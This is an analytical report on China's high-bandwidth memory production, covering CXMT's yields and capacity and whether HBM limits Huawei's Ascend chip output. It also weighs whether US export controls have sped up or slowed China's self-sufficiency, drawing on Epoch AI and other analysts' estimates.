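CXMT is also behind in the number of dies it can stack. SK Hynix already had a 12-high HBM3 stack in 2022, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Hynix Kicks Off HBM3 Mass Production, Ships to Nvidia*, and the Samsung memory in AMD's accelerator was 12-high too. In June 2026 CXMT was still struggling with 8-high stacks. SK Hynix made the dies in its 12-high HBM3E 40% thinner so that the stack would be no taller than an 8-high one. Wang and colleagues report that even the leading makers have trouble with cracking and heat in 12-high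 HBM4.

### Yield

장 reports that the latest estimates of CXMT's HBM3E yield are 40% from Morgan Stanley and about 25% from the Japanese brokerage Nomura. Reuters' sources had said 20% to 30%. The industry puts Korean yields at around 70%, although neither Samsung nor SK Hynix publishes a figure.

Morgan Stanley and Nomura may be measuring different stages of production. Nomura's figure is the yield after final testing. If Morgan Stanley's 40% covers only the dies, and 70% of stacks survive assembly, as Wang and colleagues assume for CXMT's HBM3, the overall yield is 28%, close to Nomura's figure. But if 40% is the overall yield, CXMT gets 60% more usable memory from each wafer than Nomura's estimate implies.

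CXMT's yields may be higher than those of Samsung and SK Hynix at the same stage, but the comparison is weak. Kuaikeji cites reports that the two Korean companies had HBM3E yields of only 10% to 20% in early mass production in 2024. The reports may define yield differently. CXMT may also be accepting slower stacks than Nvidia would have taken from SK Hynix, which would raise its yield without any improvement in manufacturing.

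Some people in the Chinese industry expect CXMT's yield to reach 50% to 70% in the second quarter of 2027. At the top of that range, CXMT would match the Korean makers' present yield within about eight months of starting production. 고 (2026) is less optimistic, arguing in *中CXMT D램 기술 진전···HBM은 삼성·SK와 격차* that CXMT is advancing in ordinary DRAM without narrowing the gap in HBM, where low yields raise its costs.

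### From wafers to working stacks

To see what these yields mean for output, suppose each wafer holds about 580 dies of 110 square millimetres, and each stack uses eight:

580 ÷ 8 = 72.5 stacks per wafer if nothing failed

72.5 × 25% = about 18 working stacks

72.5 × 70% = about 51 working stacks

These percentages cover all losses, from the wafer to the finished stack. A larger die of 121 square millimetres would reduce both results by about a tenth.

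The next table shows the same calculation for Wang and colleagues' estimates of how many wafers CXMT will use for HBM. Its last two columns assume that the wafers are for HBM throughout the month and ignore processing time.

| End of year | Wafers per month for HBM | Share of CXMT's capacity | Stacks per month at 25% yield | Stacks per month at 70% yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 | 2% | 91,000 | 254,000 |
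| 2026 | 30,000 | 9% | 544,000 | 1.5 million |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 13% | 1.0 million | 2.8 million |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 20% | 1.8 million | 5.1 million |

Raising the yield from 25% to 70% would increase output as much as raising the number of wafers from 30,000 to 84,000.

The forecasts are consistent with an earlier one by Patel and colleagues, who predicted in September 2025 that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026. A 25% yield would also give about 2 million if CXMT's HBM wafers rose steadily from 5,000 to 30,000 a month during the year and took five months to become finished products. Actual output was probably well below that, since CXMT started HBM3E only near the end of the year and seems not to have mass-produced HBM3.

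CXMT has plenty of wafers. Wang and colleagues expect its total capacity to reach about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, compared with 720,000 for Samsung and 595,000 for SK Hynix. Patel and colleagues say China could make tens of millions of HBM stacks a year with less than half of CXMT's wafers. Even at a poor yield of 25%, 135,000 wafers a month would produce about 29 million stacks a year. CXMT would first need far more equipment for TSVs and stacking.

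### The gap in usable memory

Wang and colleagues expect CXMT's share of the world's HBM wafers to rise from 1% in 2025 to 12% in 2028. Its share of finished stacks would be smaller. If CXMT's yield were still 25% in 2028 and everyone else's were 70%, 12% of the wafers would produce less than 5% of the stacks.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028, counting only Chinese-made memory for Huawei. Usable HBM is what remains after losses in making the memory and attaching it to processors.

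These ratios compare two customers, Nvidia and Huawei, but Epoch AI's other assumptions allow a rough conversion to the gap between Korean and Chinese memory makers. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia gets 52% of world HBM in 2026 and 44% in 2028. It assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's output in 2026 and 65% in 2028, plus all of XMC's output, which it puts at a tenth of CXMT's.

2026: 73 × (0.75 + 0.10) ÷ 0.52 ÷ 1.10 = about 108

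2028: 11 × (0.65 + 0.10) ÷ 0.44 ÷ 1.10 = about 17

The world would therefore have about 108 times as much usable HBM as CXMT and XMC make in 2026 and 17 times as much in 2028, so China's share would rise from about 1% to 6%. The gap between the memory makers is probably a little smaller than this, because Epoch AI's ratios include some losses from packaging Huawei's chips.

The 2026 ratio depends heavily on assumptions about timing. Epoch AI treats the 30,000 wafers a month as CXMT's rate at the end of the year, as Wang and colleagues do, and allows five months from starting a wafer to finishing a chip. Together these assumptions cut its estimate of Huawei's output from Chinese HBM by a factor of four. Without them, Nvidia's advantage in 2026 would be about 18 to 1. They seem reasonable, but they mean that some of the apparent catching up by 2028 comes from wafers that CXMT was due to start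 in 2026.

### Whether the gap is closing

The gap in quantity will probably narrow, since CXMT is starting from almost nothing. But if 100,000 wafers a month are 12% of the world total in 2028, the other makers will be using about 730,000 a month for HBM, more than the 500,000 that Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to have for all its products.

The gap in memory speed may widen at the same time. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in total memory bandwidth, rather than in gigabytes, will fall only from 71:1 in 2026 to 32:1 in 2028. Nvidia will be moving to faster memory, so each of its gigabytes will supply nearly three times as much bandwidth as one of Huawei's. The 2028 figure is uncertain because Nvidia has not settled how much memory its next big chip will have. Reported configurations range from 192 GB to 1 TB.

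CXMT's lag behind Korean producers in starting volume production seems to have shrunk from over four years for HBM3 to less than three for HBM3E. But this is only one step, and CXMT took it partly by skipping HBM3. A company that skips a generation can start the next one sooner without having mastered the one it skipped. If CXMT's HBM3E runs only at HBM3 speed, the gap has narrowed less than the dates suggest.

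HBM4 will be a better test. Micron began shipping it in volume in early 2026, and Samsung was expanding sales by July. CXMT would have to ship HBM4 in volume between late 2028 and early 2029 to be no further behind than it was with HBM3E. Huawei's plans suggest a slightly slower pace, if Epoch AI is right that the company expects to have memory that falls between HBM3E and HBM4 by the end of 2028.

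### Evidence that would settle the question

A teardown of a publicly sold Chinese accelerator would be the best evidence of CXMT's technology. It could identify the memory's maker and manufacturing process, count the layers and measure the die, as TechInsights did for the Korean companies' HBM3. It could not reveal the yield, but finding CXMT stacks in chips from several production batches would show that the company was making more than samples.

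A customer's approval would show that the memory works reliably beside a real processor. T-Head and Cambricon have been testing CXMT's HBM3E, and CXMT will have passed an important test if either company sells a product with it in 2027. That test would be easier than Nvidia's because Chinese designers are short of memory and may accept stacks that SK Hynix could not sell. Wang and colleagues think these designers would still choose foreign HBM3 if they could get it, so an order from a company that also had access to Korean stacks would be much stronger evidence of quality.

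The best evidence of how much HBM CXMT makes would be its HBM revenue. If it made 544,000 stacks of 24 GB a month and sold them at $15 per GB, it would earn about $590 million a quarter, or 3% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. At the higher prices Chinese buyers now pay, the share would be much larger. CXMT publishes regular accounts because it is a listed company, but it might combine HBM with other products in them.

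The opening of CXMT's HBM packaging plant in Shanghai would be a useful earlier sign. The company is spending 17.1 billion yuan (about $2.5 billion) on the plant but has reportedly delayed its start from mid-2026 to the end of the year. Until this plant or another is stacking memory at scale, more wafers will not give Chinese chip designers much more HBM.

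## Whether memory limits Huawei's output of Ascend chips

An input is a binding constraint if having more of it would raise output. For each Ascend 910C, Huawei needs two logic dies, eight HBM stacks and a slot on a packaging line. The number of packages it can start is the smallest of these three:

logic dies ÷ 2, HBM stacks ÷ 8, packaging slots

Suppose Huawei has two million dies, four million stacks and enough packaging capacity. It can start 500,000 packages before the memory runs out, with half the dies still unused. Another 800,000 stacks would let it start 100,000 more packages, while more dies would not raise output.

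The limit on Huawei's output of Ascend chips could be HBM, SMIC's output of logic dies, Huawei's remaining supply of dies made by TSMC, or advanced packaging. Several research groups have considered HBM the limit since late 2025, and they are probably right about Ascends with fast memory. But half the chips Huawei planned for 2026 seem to use no HBM, so something else may limit total output.

### How analysts came to blame memory

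At the end of 2024, the production of logic chips looked like the main limit on Huawei's output. Fortune (2024) reported in November that SMIC was struggling to make even 7-nanometre chips at steady volumes because of poor yields and unreliable production lines. Huawei could still get Korean HBM then. In April 2025, SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to have capacity for nearly 50,000 advanced wafers a month that year, but still described yield and production speed as problems. In June, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make only 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025).

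In September 2025, Patel and colleagues argued that memory was becoming the limit on Ascend output, because SMIC was adding capacity while Huawei was using up its foreign HBM. They estimated that Huawei would make 805,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and could have made 1.175 million with enough memory. For 2026, they expected about 300,000 910Cs if Huawei had only Chinese HBM, but more than 5 million if it had memory for every logic die.

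They also pointed out that in trade talks China had asked the United States to relax its controls on HBM, but had not asked for lithography machines or more access to TSMC. Chinese officials know more about their companies' shortages than outside analysts do, so the request is useful evidence that memory limits output. But the officials may also have chosen that request because they thought the United States might grant it.

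The 5 million figure depends on much better yields than SMIC probably had. A 910C die measures about 665 square millimetres, so a wafer holds about 80. Epoch AI illustrates how yield falls with die size using a 137-square-millimetre phone processor with a 70% yield. At the same defect density, only 18% of 910C dies would work, or 14 per wafer. If a fifth of packages also failed, 5 million 910Cs would take about 73,000 wafers a month. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC's total advanced capacity to be 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. But 300,000 910Cs would take only about 4,400 wafers a month, so memory would still run out first.

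Other reports continued to stress limits on logic-chip production and packaging. Later that September, Bloomberg's *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reported that Huawei planned to make 600,000 910Cs and 100,000 of a successor for 2026. Its sources called production yields underwhelming and blamed the shortage partly on the difficulty of packaging two dies together. In November the Chinese authorities were rationing SMIC's output in Huawei's favour, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in TrendForce's *SMIC Reportedly Rations Output as China Faces Widening AI Chip Crunch*.

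In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025), McGuire noted that Huawei's 950 would have less computing power than the 910C, and took this as a possible sign that SMIC could not make the older chip's dies in quantity. The House Select Committee on China (2025) argued similarly in a letter to the Commerce Department. The letter also cited a report that White House officials expected Huawei's capacity for 910Cs to reach "a few million" in 2026.

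| Estimate | Ascends in 2025 | Ascends in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kessler, June 2025 | 200,000 | – |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 805,000 | 300,000 with Chinese HBM only |
| Bloomberg, September 2025 | 300,000 (910C only) | 700,000 |
| McGuire, December 2025 | 400,000 (high case 800,000) | 1 million (high case 2 million) |
| White House, December 2025 | – | "a few million" (910C only) |
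| Epoch AI, 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

Kessler's figure looks too low to include all Ascend chips, because Huawei had enough TSMC dies and Korean memory to make far more than 200,000. McGuire cites SemiAnalysis for an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025, but Patel and colleagues' figure for that year was 805,000. Their forecast of 250,000 to 300,000 was for 2026 and assumed that Huawei would have only Chinese memory.

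### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

To estimate Ascend output, Epoch AI works out how much memory Huawei can get from each source, allows for losses in packaging, and divides by the amount each chip needs. It assigns each kind of memory to the chip that can use it, so the old HBM2E goes into 910Cs and faster HBM into 950DTs. For the 950PR it uses Huawei's reported sales plan.

The last two columns of the table below apply each chip's published speed to Epoch AI's unit counts.

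| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100-equivalents | Share of total memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 | 31% |
| 910C | 2024 stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 | 36% |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 | 25% |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 | 8% |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 | 100% |

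Foreign HBM goes into about a third of Huawei's Ascend chips but supplies 44% of the total memory bandwidth. Huawei's total of 880,000 H100-equivalents is less than 4% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, that figure reaches only 6%.

The figure for Chinese HBM depends heavily on timing. With Epoch AI's five-month lag, a memory wafer started in August 2026 adds nothing to that year's output. The 240,000 950DTs would need 960,000 working stacks, or 1.2 million if a fifth of packages failed, and CXMT and XMC would have to have started all the wafers for them by the end of July. But CXMT was only beginning to make HBM3E that summer, and Downing found no volume production in China even in late November. Most of these 950DTs will probably arrive in 2027, if at all. Without them, the total for 2026 is about 1.26 million.

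AI Frontiers is much more optimistic about Chinese HBM. It expects China to make about 7 million "dies" in 2026, enough for 600,000 chips with eight stacks each and a 70% packaging yield. The sum works only if "dies" means stacks:

7 million × 70% ÷ 8 = about 610,000 chips

Seven million dies would make only 875,000 stacks of eight dies each, enough for about 77,000 chips. CXMT seems to have started too late to make seven million stacks, which is more than three times the 2 million that Patel and colleagues expected from it.

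The figure of 750,000 950PRs is a planned total. According to RTHK's *Huawei ascends in chip stakes with giant orders* (2026), two insiders gave Reuters the number in March, before mass production began. They expected full shipments only in the second half of the year. They also said the 950PR uses ordinary DDR memory, which supports Epoch AI's view that the chip has no true HBM.

Epoch AI notes that its total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. The match gives the estimate some support, but the two figures are only partly independent because half of Epoch AI's total comes from Huawei's plan.

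Revenue provides another rough check. Huawei expects about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, according to Wu's Financial Times report, *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to hit ~$12B in 2026*. Selling 750,000 units of the 950PR at 50,000 yuan each, the price Reuters' sources gave, would bring in $5.6 billion. Selling 430,000 units of the 910C at 90,000 yuan each, its price at the start of the year, would bring in another $5.8 billion. That leaves about $600 million for 950DTs, enough for only 30,000 at the $20,000 each that Epoch AI assumes. Large customers may pay less, and Huawei keeps some chips for its own cloud business, so the forecast does not rule out 1.5 million units, but it fits better with a total that includes few 950DTs.

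The Institute for Progress gives a lower range. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that the institute expects Huawei to make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026. At Epoch AI's ratio of 6.75 Ascend 950s to one B300, that is about 420,000 to 1.1 million 950s.

None of these totals shows that memory limits Huawei's output of Ascend chips. Epoch AI assumes that it does, and says its figures for production with Chinese HBM would be upper bounds if logic or packaging ran short first.

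### What chip prices reveal

The 950DT cost more than 250,000 yuan a card in September, 20% to 50% more than Huawei had quoted two months earlier, according to Reuters' *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX also raised their prices. Reuters' sources blamed the cost of HBM, which they said Chinese companies were buying on the grey market for several times what buyers elsewhere paid.

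High demand could explain much of this. ByteDance and Alibaba were planning orders for the 950PR in March, and the 910C was sold out by August. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted at its September conference that supply could not keep up. When demand exceeds supply, prices rise whether the scarce part is memory, logic or packaging.

The price of the 950PR suggests that HBM was not the only cause of the price increases. It rose by about a third, from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000. The 910C, which does use HBM, rose by only about 22%, from 90,000 to 110,000. Ordinary DRAM also became much more expensive in 2026, which would have raised the cost of a 950PR, but demand or a shortage of logic dies could also have raised its price.

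The difference in price between the 950PR and the 950DT is a better test of whether memory limits output, because the two chips have the same computing die. A shortage of these dies would make both chips more expensive. If HBM were plentiful, Huawei could combine it with more of the dies and sell them as 950DTs until the difference fell to roughly the extra cost of memory and packaging.

| | Without HBM (yuan) | With HBM (yuan) | Difference (yuan) |
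|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026, expected | 50,000 | 70,000 | 20,000 |
| September 2026 | 80,000 | 250,000 | 170,000 |

Reuters' sources did not name the March version with HBM, so it may not have been the 950DT. If it was, the difference grew by 150,000 yuan, or about $22,000. For a chip with four stacks, the rise in the Shenzhen broker's price for smuggled HBM3E would add about $14,000. Memory costs could therefore explain well over half of the increase, and customers' willingness to pay for faster chips could explain the rest.

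Demand was probably necessary for these price rises, but it does not alone explain why the price of the version with HBM rose so much more. Customers wanted more bandwidth than Huawei could supply, and Huawei could not simply move dies from one product to the other. The evidence suggests that memory limits Huawei's output of at least the 950DT.

### Customers who must find their own memory

A more direct sign is that Huawei has reportedly asked some customers to find the Korean memory for the 960DT themselves. Stan relayed this from a November 2026 report by The Information, whose sources included Huawei customers.

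Huawei's request for memory suggests that it expects memory to run out before logic, even at the much larger scale it plans for 2027. If it expected to have no spare logic dies or packaging slots, it would have little reason to ask, because a customer who brought HBM would still have to wait for a processor.

Another possible explanation is that Huawei wants customers to pay grey-market prices directly and take the legal risk of buying smuggled goods. It might prefer that arrangement even if memory were only expensive. The report also rests on unnamed sources and concerns a chip that Huawei had not yet released. It is still stronger evidence than a general complaint about shortages, because it identifies the part Huawei lacks.

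### Whether logic could run out first

The strongest technical doubts concern SMIC's newest process, N+3, which Epoch AI says SMIC uses for the 950 and 960. TechInsights took apart a Huawei phone processor made on N+3 and confirmed that the process works for small chips. But TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concludes that yields will be too low for large data-centre chips. SMIC has no EUV machines, so it relies on multipatterning, which SemiAnalysis says adds cost and risk with each new step.

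Huawei's design choices suggest that it shares some of this concern. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the 950 has two of about 400. At the defect density in Epoch AI's phone example, 35% of the smaller dies would work, compared with 18% of the larger ones, and a wafer would provide about 50 good dies instead of 14. This gain in output is a more likely reason for the 950's lower computing power than an inability to make 910C dies. But Huawei would have had less reason to shrink its dies if it had far more logic dies than it could use.

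SMIC can start more wafers, so low yield does not necessarily make logic dies the limit on Ascend output. Epoch AI's estimate includes 1.07 million Ascend 950s. At two dies each and an 80% packaging yield, Huawei would need about 2.7 million good dies to make them.

| Share of 950 dies that work | Wafers needed per month |
|---|---|
| 35% | 4,500 |
| 20% | 7,800 |
| 10% | 15,500 |
| 5% | 31,100 |

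TMTPost's *华为43%，寒武11%* puts Huawei's share of SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026 at 43%. If the total is 60,000 wafers a month, Huawei gets about 26,000. Ascend 950 dies alone would use all of that capacity only if their yield were as low as about 6%.

This comparison probably makes logic look more plentiful than it is. SMIC's advanced capacity includes older 7-nanometre lines, and only the N+3 lines can make 950 dies. Huawei also needs wafers for phone processors, which are smaller and yield better. Cambricon and other Chinese designers want the same capacity, according to Tom's Hardware. If SMIC had only 10,000 N+3 wafers a month and half went to phone processors, the remaining 5,000 would be barely enough even at a 35% yield.

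SMIC used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce, but much of the new demand was for older kinds of chip that support AI processors, such as power-management chips. The overall figure therefore does not show whether memory limits Ascend output. The supply of logic chips may also grow outside SMIC, as TrendForce reports that the Chinese foundry Hua Hong and several firms linked to Huawei are moving into advanced production.

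### The last TSMC dies

Apart from memory, the 910C also faces a shortage of logic dies. Patel and colleagues' production figures for 2024 and 2025 imply that Huawei used about 2.5 million dies, with nearly 2 million going into finished chips and the rest lost in failed packages. If all of these came from the 2.9 million dies that TSMC made, Huawei entered 2026 with about 440,000 left, enough for only about 180,000 more 910Cs.

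Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 430,000 Ascend chips. For the other 250,000, SMIC would have to supply about 630,000 good dies, made in 2026 or earlier. At an 18% yield, that would take about 44,000 wafers, or 3,700 a month for a year. Patel and colleagues thought SMIC was already making 910C dies in large numbers in 2025, and expected many to go unused for lack of memory. If they were right, Huawei should have plenty of dies.

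McGuire considers it possible that SMIC made few or none of the dies in existing 910Bs and 910Cs. The House committee doubted that China could make the 910C "at scale, or even at all". In that case, the supply of TSMC dies would limit output of the 910C, and Huawei would have some HBM2E left over. The TSMC dies that TechInsights found in its samples fit both this view and that of Patel and colleagues, because Huawei would naturally have used its better foreign dies first. A 910C with SMIC dies and a recent manufacturing date would be good evidence for Patel and colleagues' account.

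### Packaging and the chips without HBM

A higher packaging yield would help Huawei whichever part is scarce, because a failed package wastes both logic and memory. Raising the yield from 80% to 90% would produce an eighth more chips from the same parts. Chinese packaging capacity could also limit output, and Bloomberg's sources thought packaging problems had already held back the 910C. They said Huawei had improved its output meaningfully over the summer of 2025. The 950PR is probably easier to package because its memory modules seem to sit farther from the processor and may not need an interposer.

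The main objection to the claim that HBM limits Huawei's total output is the 950PR, which Huawei can make without any HBM stacks. Huawei planned to make 750,000 of them, and their price rose by a third, which suggests that customers wanted more. If so, Huawei was short of something else, possibly N+3 dies, packaging or ordinary DRAM, which was also scarce in 2026. Huawei may also have held back logic dies for the 950DT because it sells for three times as much.

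If logic is scarce, more HBM would change which chips Huawei makes but not how many. Making 100,000 950DTs instead of 950PRs would leave computing power unchanged but add 240,000 TB/s of memory bandwidth, about 6% of the total for 2026. Buyers would value the extra bandwidth highly because they cannot run large AI services well on prefill chips alone.

The supply of HBM very probably limits how many fast-memory Ascends Huawei can sell, and so how much text its customers can generate. Whether it also limits the total number of Ascends depends on how many more logic dies Huawei could get. Patel and colleagues' forecast for 2026 implied millions of spare dies, but only at yields that SMIC probably did not reach.

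### Why chip performance matters more by 2028

Epoch AI expects memory to explain less of Huawei's disadvantage as CXMT expands. It attributes the gap in computing power between Nvidia's output and what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM to two factors, the amount of usable HBM and the computing power each company's chips have per gigabyte of it.

2026: 73 times the memory × 2.7 times the computing power per gigabyte = about 200

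2028: 11 times the memory × 9.1 times the computing power per gigabyte = about 100

In 2026, memory accounts for far more of the gap between Huawei and Nvidia than chip performance does. If Huawei had as much HBM as Nvidia, the gap would shrink from about 200-fold to less than threefold. In 2028 the same change would still leave a ninefold gap, because Nvidia's chips will be so much faster. Memory and chip performance would then matter about equally, so even on Epoch AI's figures, the shortage of HBM would remain a severe handicap.

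Part of this shift comes from how much memory each company chooses to put on a chip. Huawei's 960 has twice the computing power of the 950DT but three times the memory of the 950DT's 96 GB version, so Huawei gets less computing power from each gigabyte. Nvidia may be getting more. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia's Rubin Ultra chip will have 256 GB in 2028, although early reports said 1 TB. With 1 TB and the same processor, Nvidia would get only a little over twice as much computing power per gigabyte as Huawei, a slightly smaller advantage than in 2026.

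Huawei could also put less memory on each chip and make more chips. It would then need more logic dies for the same amount of HBM, and Epoch AI warns that SMIC's output could become the bottleneck. Huawei could instead make more chips without HBM. Epoch AI sees no sign of this in Huawei's published memory plans through 2029, but Peddie reports that Huawei has split the 960 into two versions, as it did with the 950. One of them may again use cheaper memory.

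### The tenfold smuggling scenario

Epoch AI also asks what would happen if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese makers supplied to it.

| Scenario | Huawei's output (H100-equivalents) | Compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources of memory | 880,000 | Under 4% |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | Just under 1 million | About 1% |
| 2028, with ten times as much smuggled HBM | About 11 million | About 11% |
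| 2030, very fast growth in Chinese HBM | 12–18 million | 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

Smuggling on the scale of this scenario is very unlikely, and even then Huawei's output would be only about a ninth of Nvidia's. More realistic amounts could still matter a great deal to Huawei. If it had enough logic and packaging, smuggled HBM equal to its Chinese supply would double its output of chips that use HBM.

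Memory probably would not limit Huawei's output at ten times the Chinese supply of high-bandwidth memory. An Ascend 960 has about the computing power of one H100, so Huawei would need to make roughly 11 million of them to use all that memory. SMIC will make the 960 on the same process as the 950, so doubling the 950's performance probably takes about twice the silicon, or the equivalent of four 400-square-millimetre dies. At a 35% die yield and an 80% packaging yield, 11 million chips would take about 91,000 wafers a month. Patel and colleagues expect SMIC's entire advanced capacity to be 80,000 wafers a month in 2027, and Huawei has to share it. Unless SMIC's yields or capacity improved a lot, Huawei would run out of logic dies long before it used up the memory.

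## Whether the controls speed or slow China's self-sufficiency

Until the US banned HBM sales to China in December 2024, Chinese chip designers could buy Samsung's HBM and had little reason to wait for worse memory from CXMT. Critics say the ban gave CXMT a captive market and gave Beijing an urgency it had lacked, so China will make its own HBM sooner than it would have otherwise. Supporters say China was already set on making HBM, and that the ban has deprived it of years of good foreign memory in the meantime.

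Both arguments can be partly right because the United States restricts both HBM sales to China and the equipment used to make HBM. The sales ban increases demand for CXMT's HBM, while the equipment controls make it harder to manufacture. A sales ban without equipment controls would be close to ideal for CXMT, whereas equipment controls alone would leave it short of tools and still competing with Samsung.

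### The case on each side

Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell make the fullest case that the controls have backfired, in CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, which covers chips in general. They say Beijing pressed Chinese companies for decades to buy Chinese chips, with disappointing results because foreign chips were better. The controls gave those companies a reason to switch, because they might now lose a foreign supplier overnight. Chinese suppliers got the orders, and with them a chance to develop their products around customers' needs. Shivakumar and colleagues conclude that the controls may achieve what decades of industrial policy could not.

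Epoch AI describes a similar process in software. Chinese AI laboratories that cannot get enough Nvidia chips have to run their models on Huawei's, and the faults they find help Huawei improve its programming tools. Epoch AI says this process is only beginning and the laboratories still use Nvidia hardware when they can get it.

AI Frontiers takes the opposite view on HBM, arguing that the controls are working but have gaps, and that each gap helps China catch up. Zakaria expects a lack of advanced equipment to keep holding back Chinese HBM if the controls stay in place.

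Some analysts expected both effects from the start. The day after BIS published the rule, TrendForce's *Latest US Rules Targeting Direct Export of HBM Will Hinder Development* (2024) predicted that the same package would force Chinese designers to rely on domestic HBM and impede its development. Wang thought the ban would draw customers and investment to Chinese HBM but make progress slower and more expensive. He also blamed China's lag more on underinvestment than on export controls. If he was right, critics have a point, because a ban that attracts investment removes the main cause of the lag.

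### China's supply of HBM since the ban

There is little dispute that the ban has reduced China's supply. A rough calculation suggests by how much. According to AI Frontiers, Huawei and Baidu bought 6 million stacks from Samsung in about nine months before the rule, or 8 million a year. At that rate they would have bought 16 million in 2025 and 2026. Chinese companies reportedly bought 7 million stacks in the final rush, and Epoch AI's estimates of smuggling since then come to about 2.6 million stacks of 16 GB:

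16 − 7 − 2.6 = 6.4 million stacks lost

At an 80% packaging yield, that is enough memory for about 640,000 Ascend 910Cs.

The rate of 8 million a year probably overstates normal demand, because buyers were already stockpiling. Wang estimates that Chinese AI chips used only about 1% of the world's HBM in 2024, yet China provided a fifth of Samsung's HBM revenue, so much of what Chinese companies bought that year must have gone into storage. But demand has grown a lot since then, and without the ban Chinese companies could have moved on to HBM3E, which is about three times as fast as the HBM2E in the stockpile.

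### What China had begun before December 2024

China's drive for HBM started before the ban. Shivakumar and colleagues date Beijing's largest chip programme to 2014 and 2015, and estimate public spending on it at about $150 billion.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2014–15 | Beijing launches its largest chip programme |
| 2016 | Zhu Yiming and the city of Hefei start CXMT |
| October 2022 | US restricts equipment for advanced DRAM |
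| February 2024 | CXMT reportedly begins buying tools for HBM |
| 2024 | XMC begins an HBM packaging project |
| **December 2024** | **US bans HBM sales to China** |
| October 2025 | CXMT has reportedly delivered HBM3 samples to Huawei |
| November 2026 | CXMT reportedly starts mass-producing HBM3E |

China's effort to make its own HBM began before the ban. When BIS published the ban, Rhodium Group already described XMC as a company developing HBM, and Wang cited reports that Huawei and the government were supporting local production.

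Critics can answer that earlier American measures did. Huawei lost TSMC as a supplier in 2020, and CXMT reportedly began buying HBM tools just after American commentators suggested restricting them. This is reasonable, but the AI boom explains the timing at least as well. Memory makers everywhere neglected HBM until about 2022, according to Wang. By early 2024, SK Hynix was making a lot of money from it. A company that wanted to compete with SK Hynix would probably have entered the market then, whatever the US government did.

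### Whether the captive market has sped up CXMT

The ban could still have sped up an existing project, but the change in Wang's estimates is weak evidence that it did. In December 2024 he put CXMT six to eight years behind the leaders. *Mapping China's HBM Advances*, which he wrote after Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025, put the gap at three to four years. Developing a new generation of HBM takes years, so a ban could hardly have halved the gap so quickly. The change more likely reflects better information and CXMT's progress in ordinary DRAM.

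CXMT's use of its factories is better evidence. Wang and colleagues estimate that a year after the ban, only about 2% of its wafers were for HBM. If a captive market had been a powerful incentive, CXMT should have moved more of its capacity to HBM by then. It had good reasons not to, since its HBM yields were poor and ordinary DRAM was more profitable.

Huawei's orders have not clearly shifted to CXMT's HBM either. Huawei has received samples, but the often-cited figure of 75% of CXMT's output going to Huawei is an assumption in Epoch AI's model. The clearest change in Huawei's products is the 950PR, which seems to use ordinary memory, probably from CXMT. Huawei has also reportedly told some customers that a large share of its next flagship chips will use Korean memory.

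The rule also doesn't fully keep foreign HBM out of China. Wang and colleagues say that some Chinese companies still obtain foreign HBM3 through overseas offices or partner companies in third countries. CXMT loses few sales this way so far because it has so little HBM to sell. Having customers who can't buy foreign HBM will matter more once it produces in volume.

The best evidence that the controls have backfired is the price of HBM in China. At $15 per GB, the price Epoch AI uses for smuggled stacks, CXMT would earn much less from a wafer of HBM than from one of ordinary DRAM, so it would have no commercial reason to make HBM. The Chinese grey-market price was about eleven times higher in November 2026, so HBM could be worth making even at poor yields. Chinese designers are also testing stacks that they might not consider if they could buy Korean ones freely. The ban has therefore probably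 strengthened CXMT's incentive to make HBM, though mainly since the stockpile began to run out.

How much would CXMT have to speed up to make up for the lost imports? Suppose the ban brought its whole expansion forward by one year. On Wang and colleagues' forecasts of wafer capacity, and at a 25% yield, CXMT would make about 16.9 million stacks in 2028. Without the ban it would make only what they forecast for 2027, about 9.3 million:

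16.9 − 9.3 = 7.6 million extra stacks in 2028

That is slightly less than the 8 million stacks a year that Huawei and Baidu were buying before the ban. A full year's acceleration would roughly replace the lost imports in 2028, though with slower memory, and would not make up for the earlier shortages. If China would normally have imported only 4 million stacks a year, about six months' acceleration would be enough.

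### Growth from the world memory shortage

CXMT's rapid growth since the ban looks like support for the backfire argument, but most of it comes from the world memory shortage. Wang and colleagues report that its average price rose by 63%, 68% and 57% in three successive quarters up to March 2026:

1.63 × 1.68 × 1.57 = 4.3

Its revenue in the last of those quarters was about eight times what it had been a year earlier. If prices were flat in the quarter before the rises began, the amount of memory it sold less than doubled.

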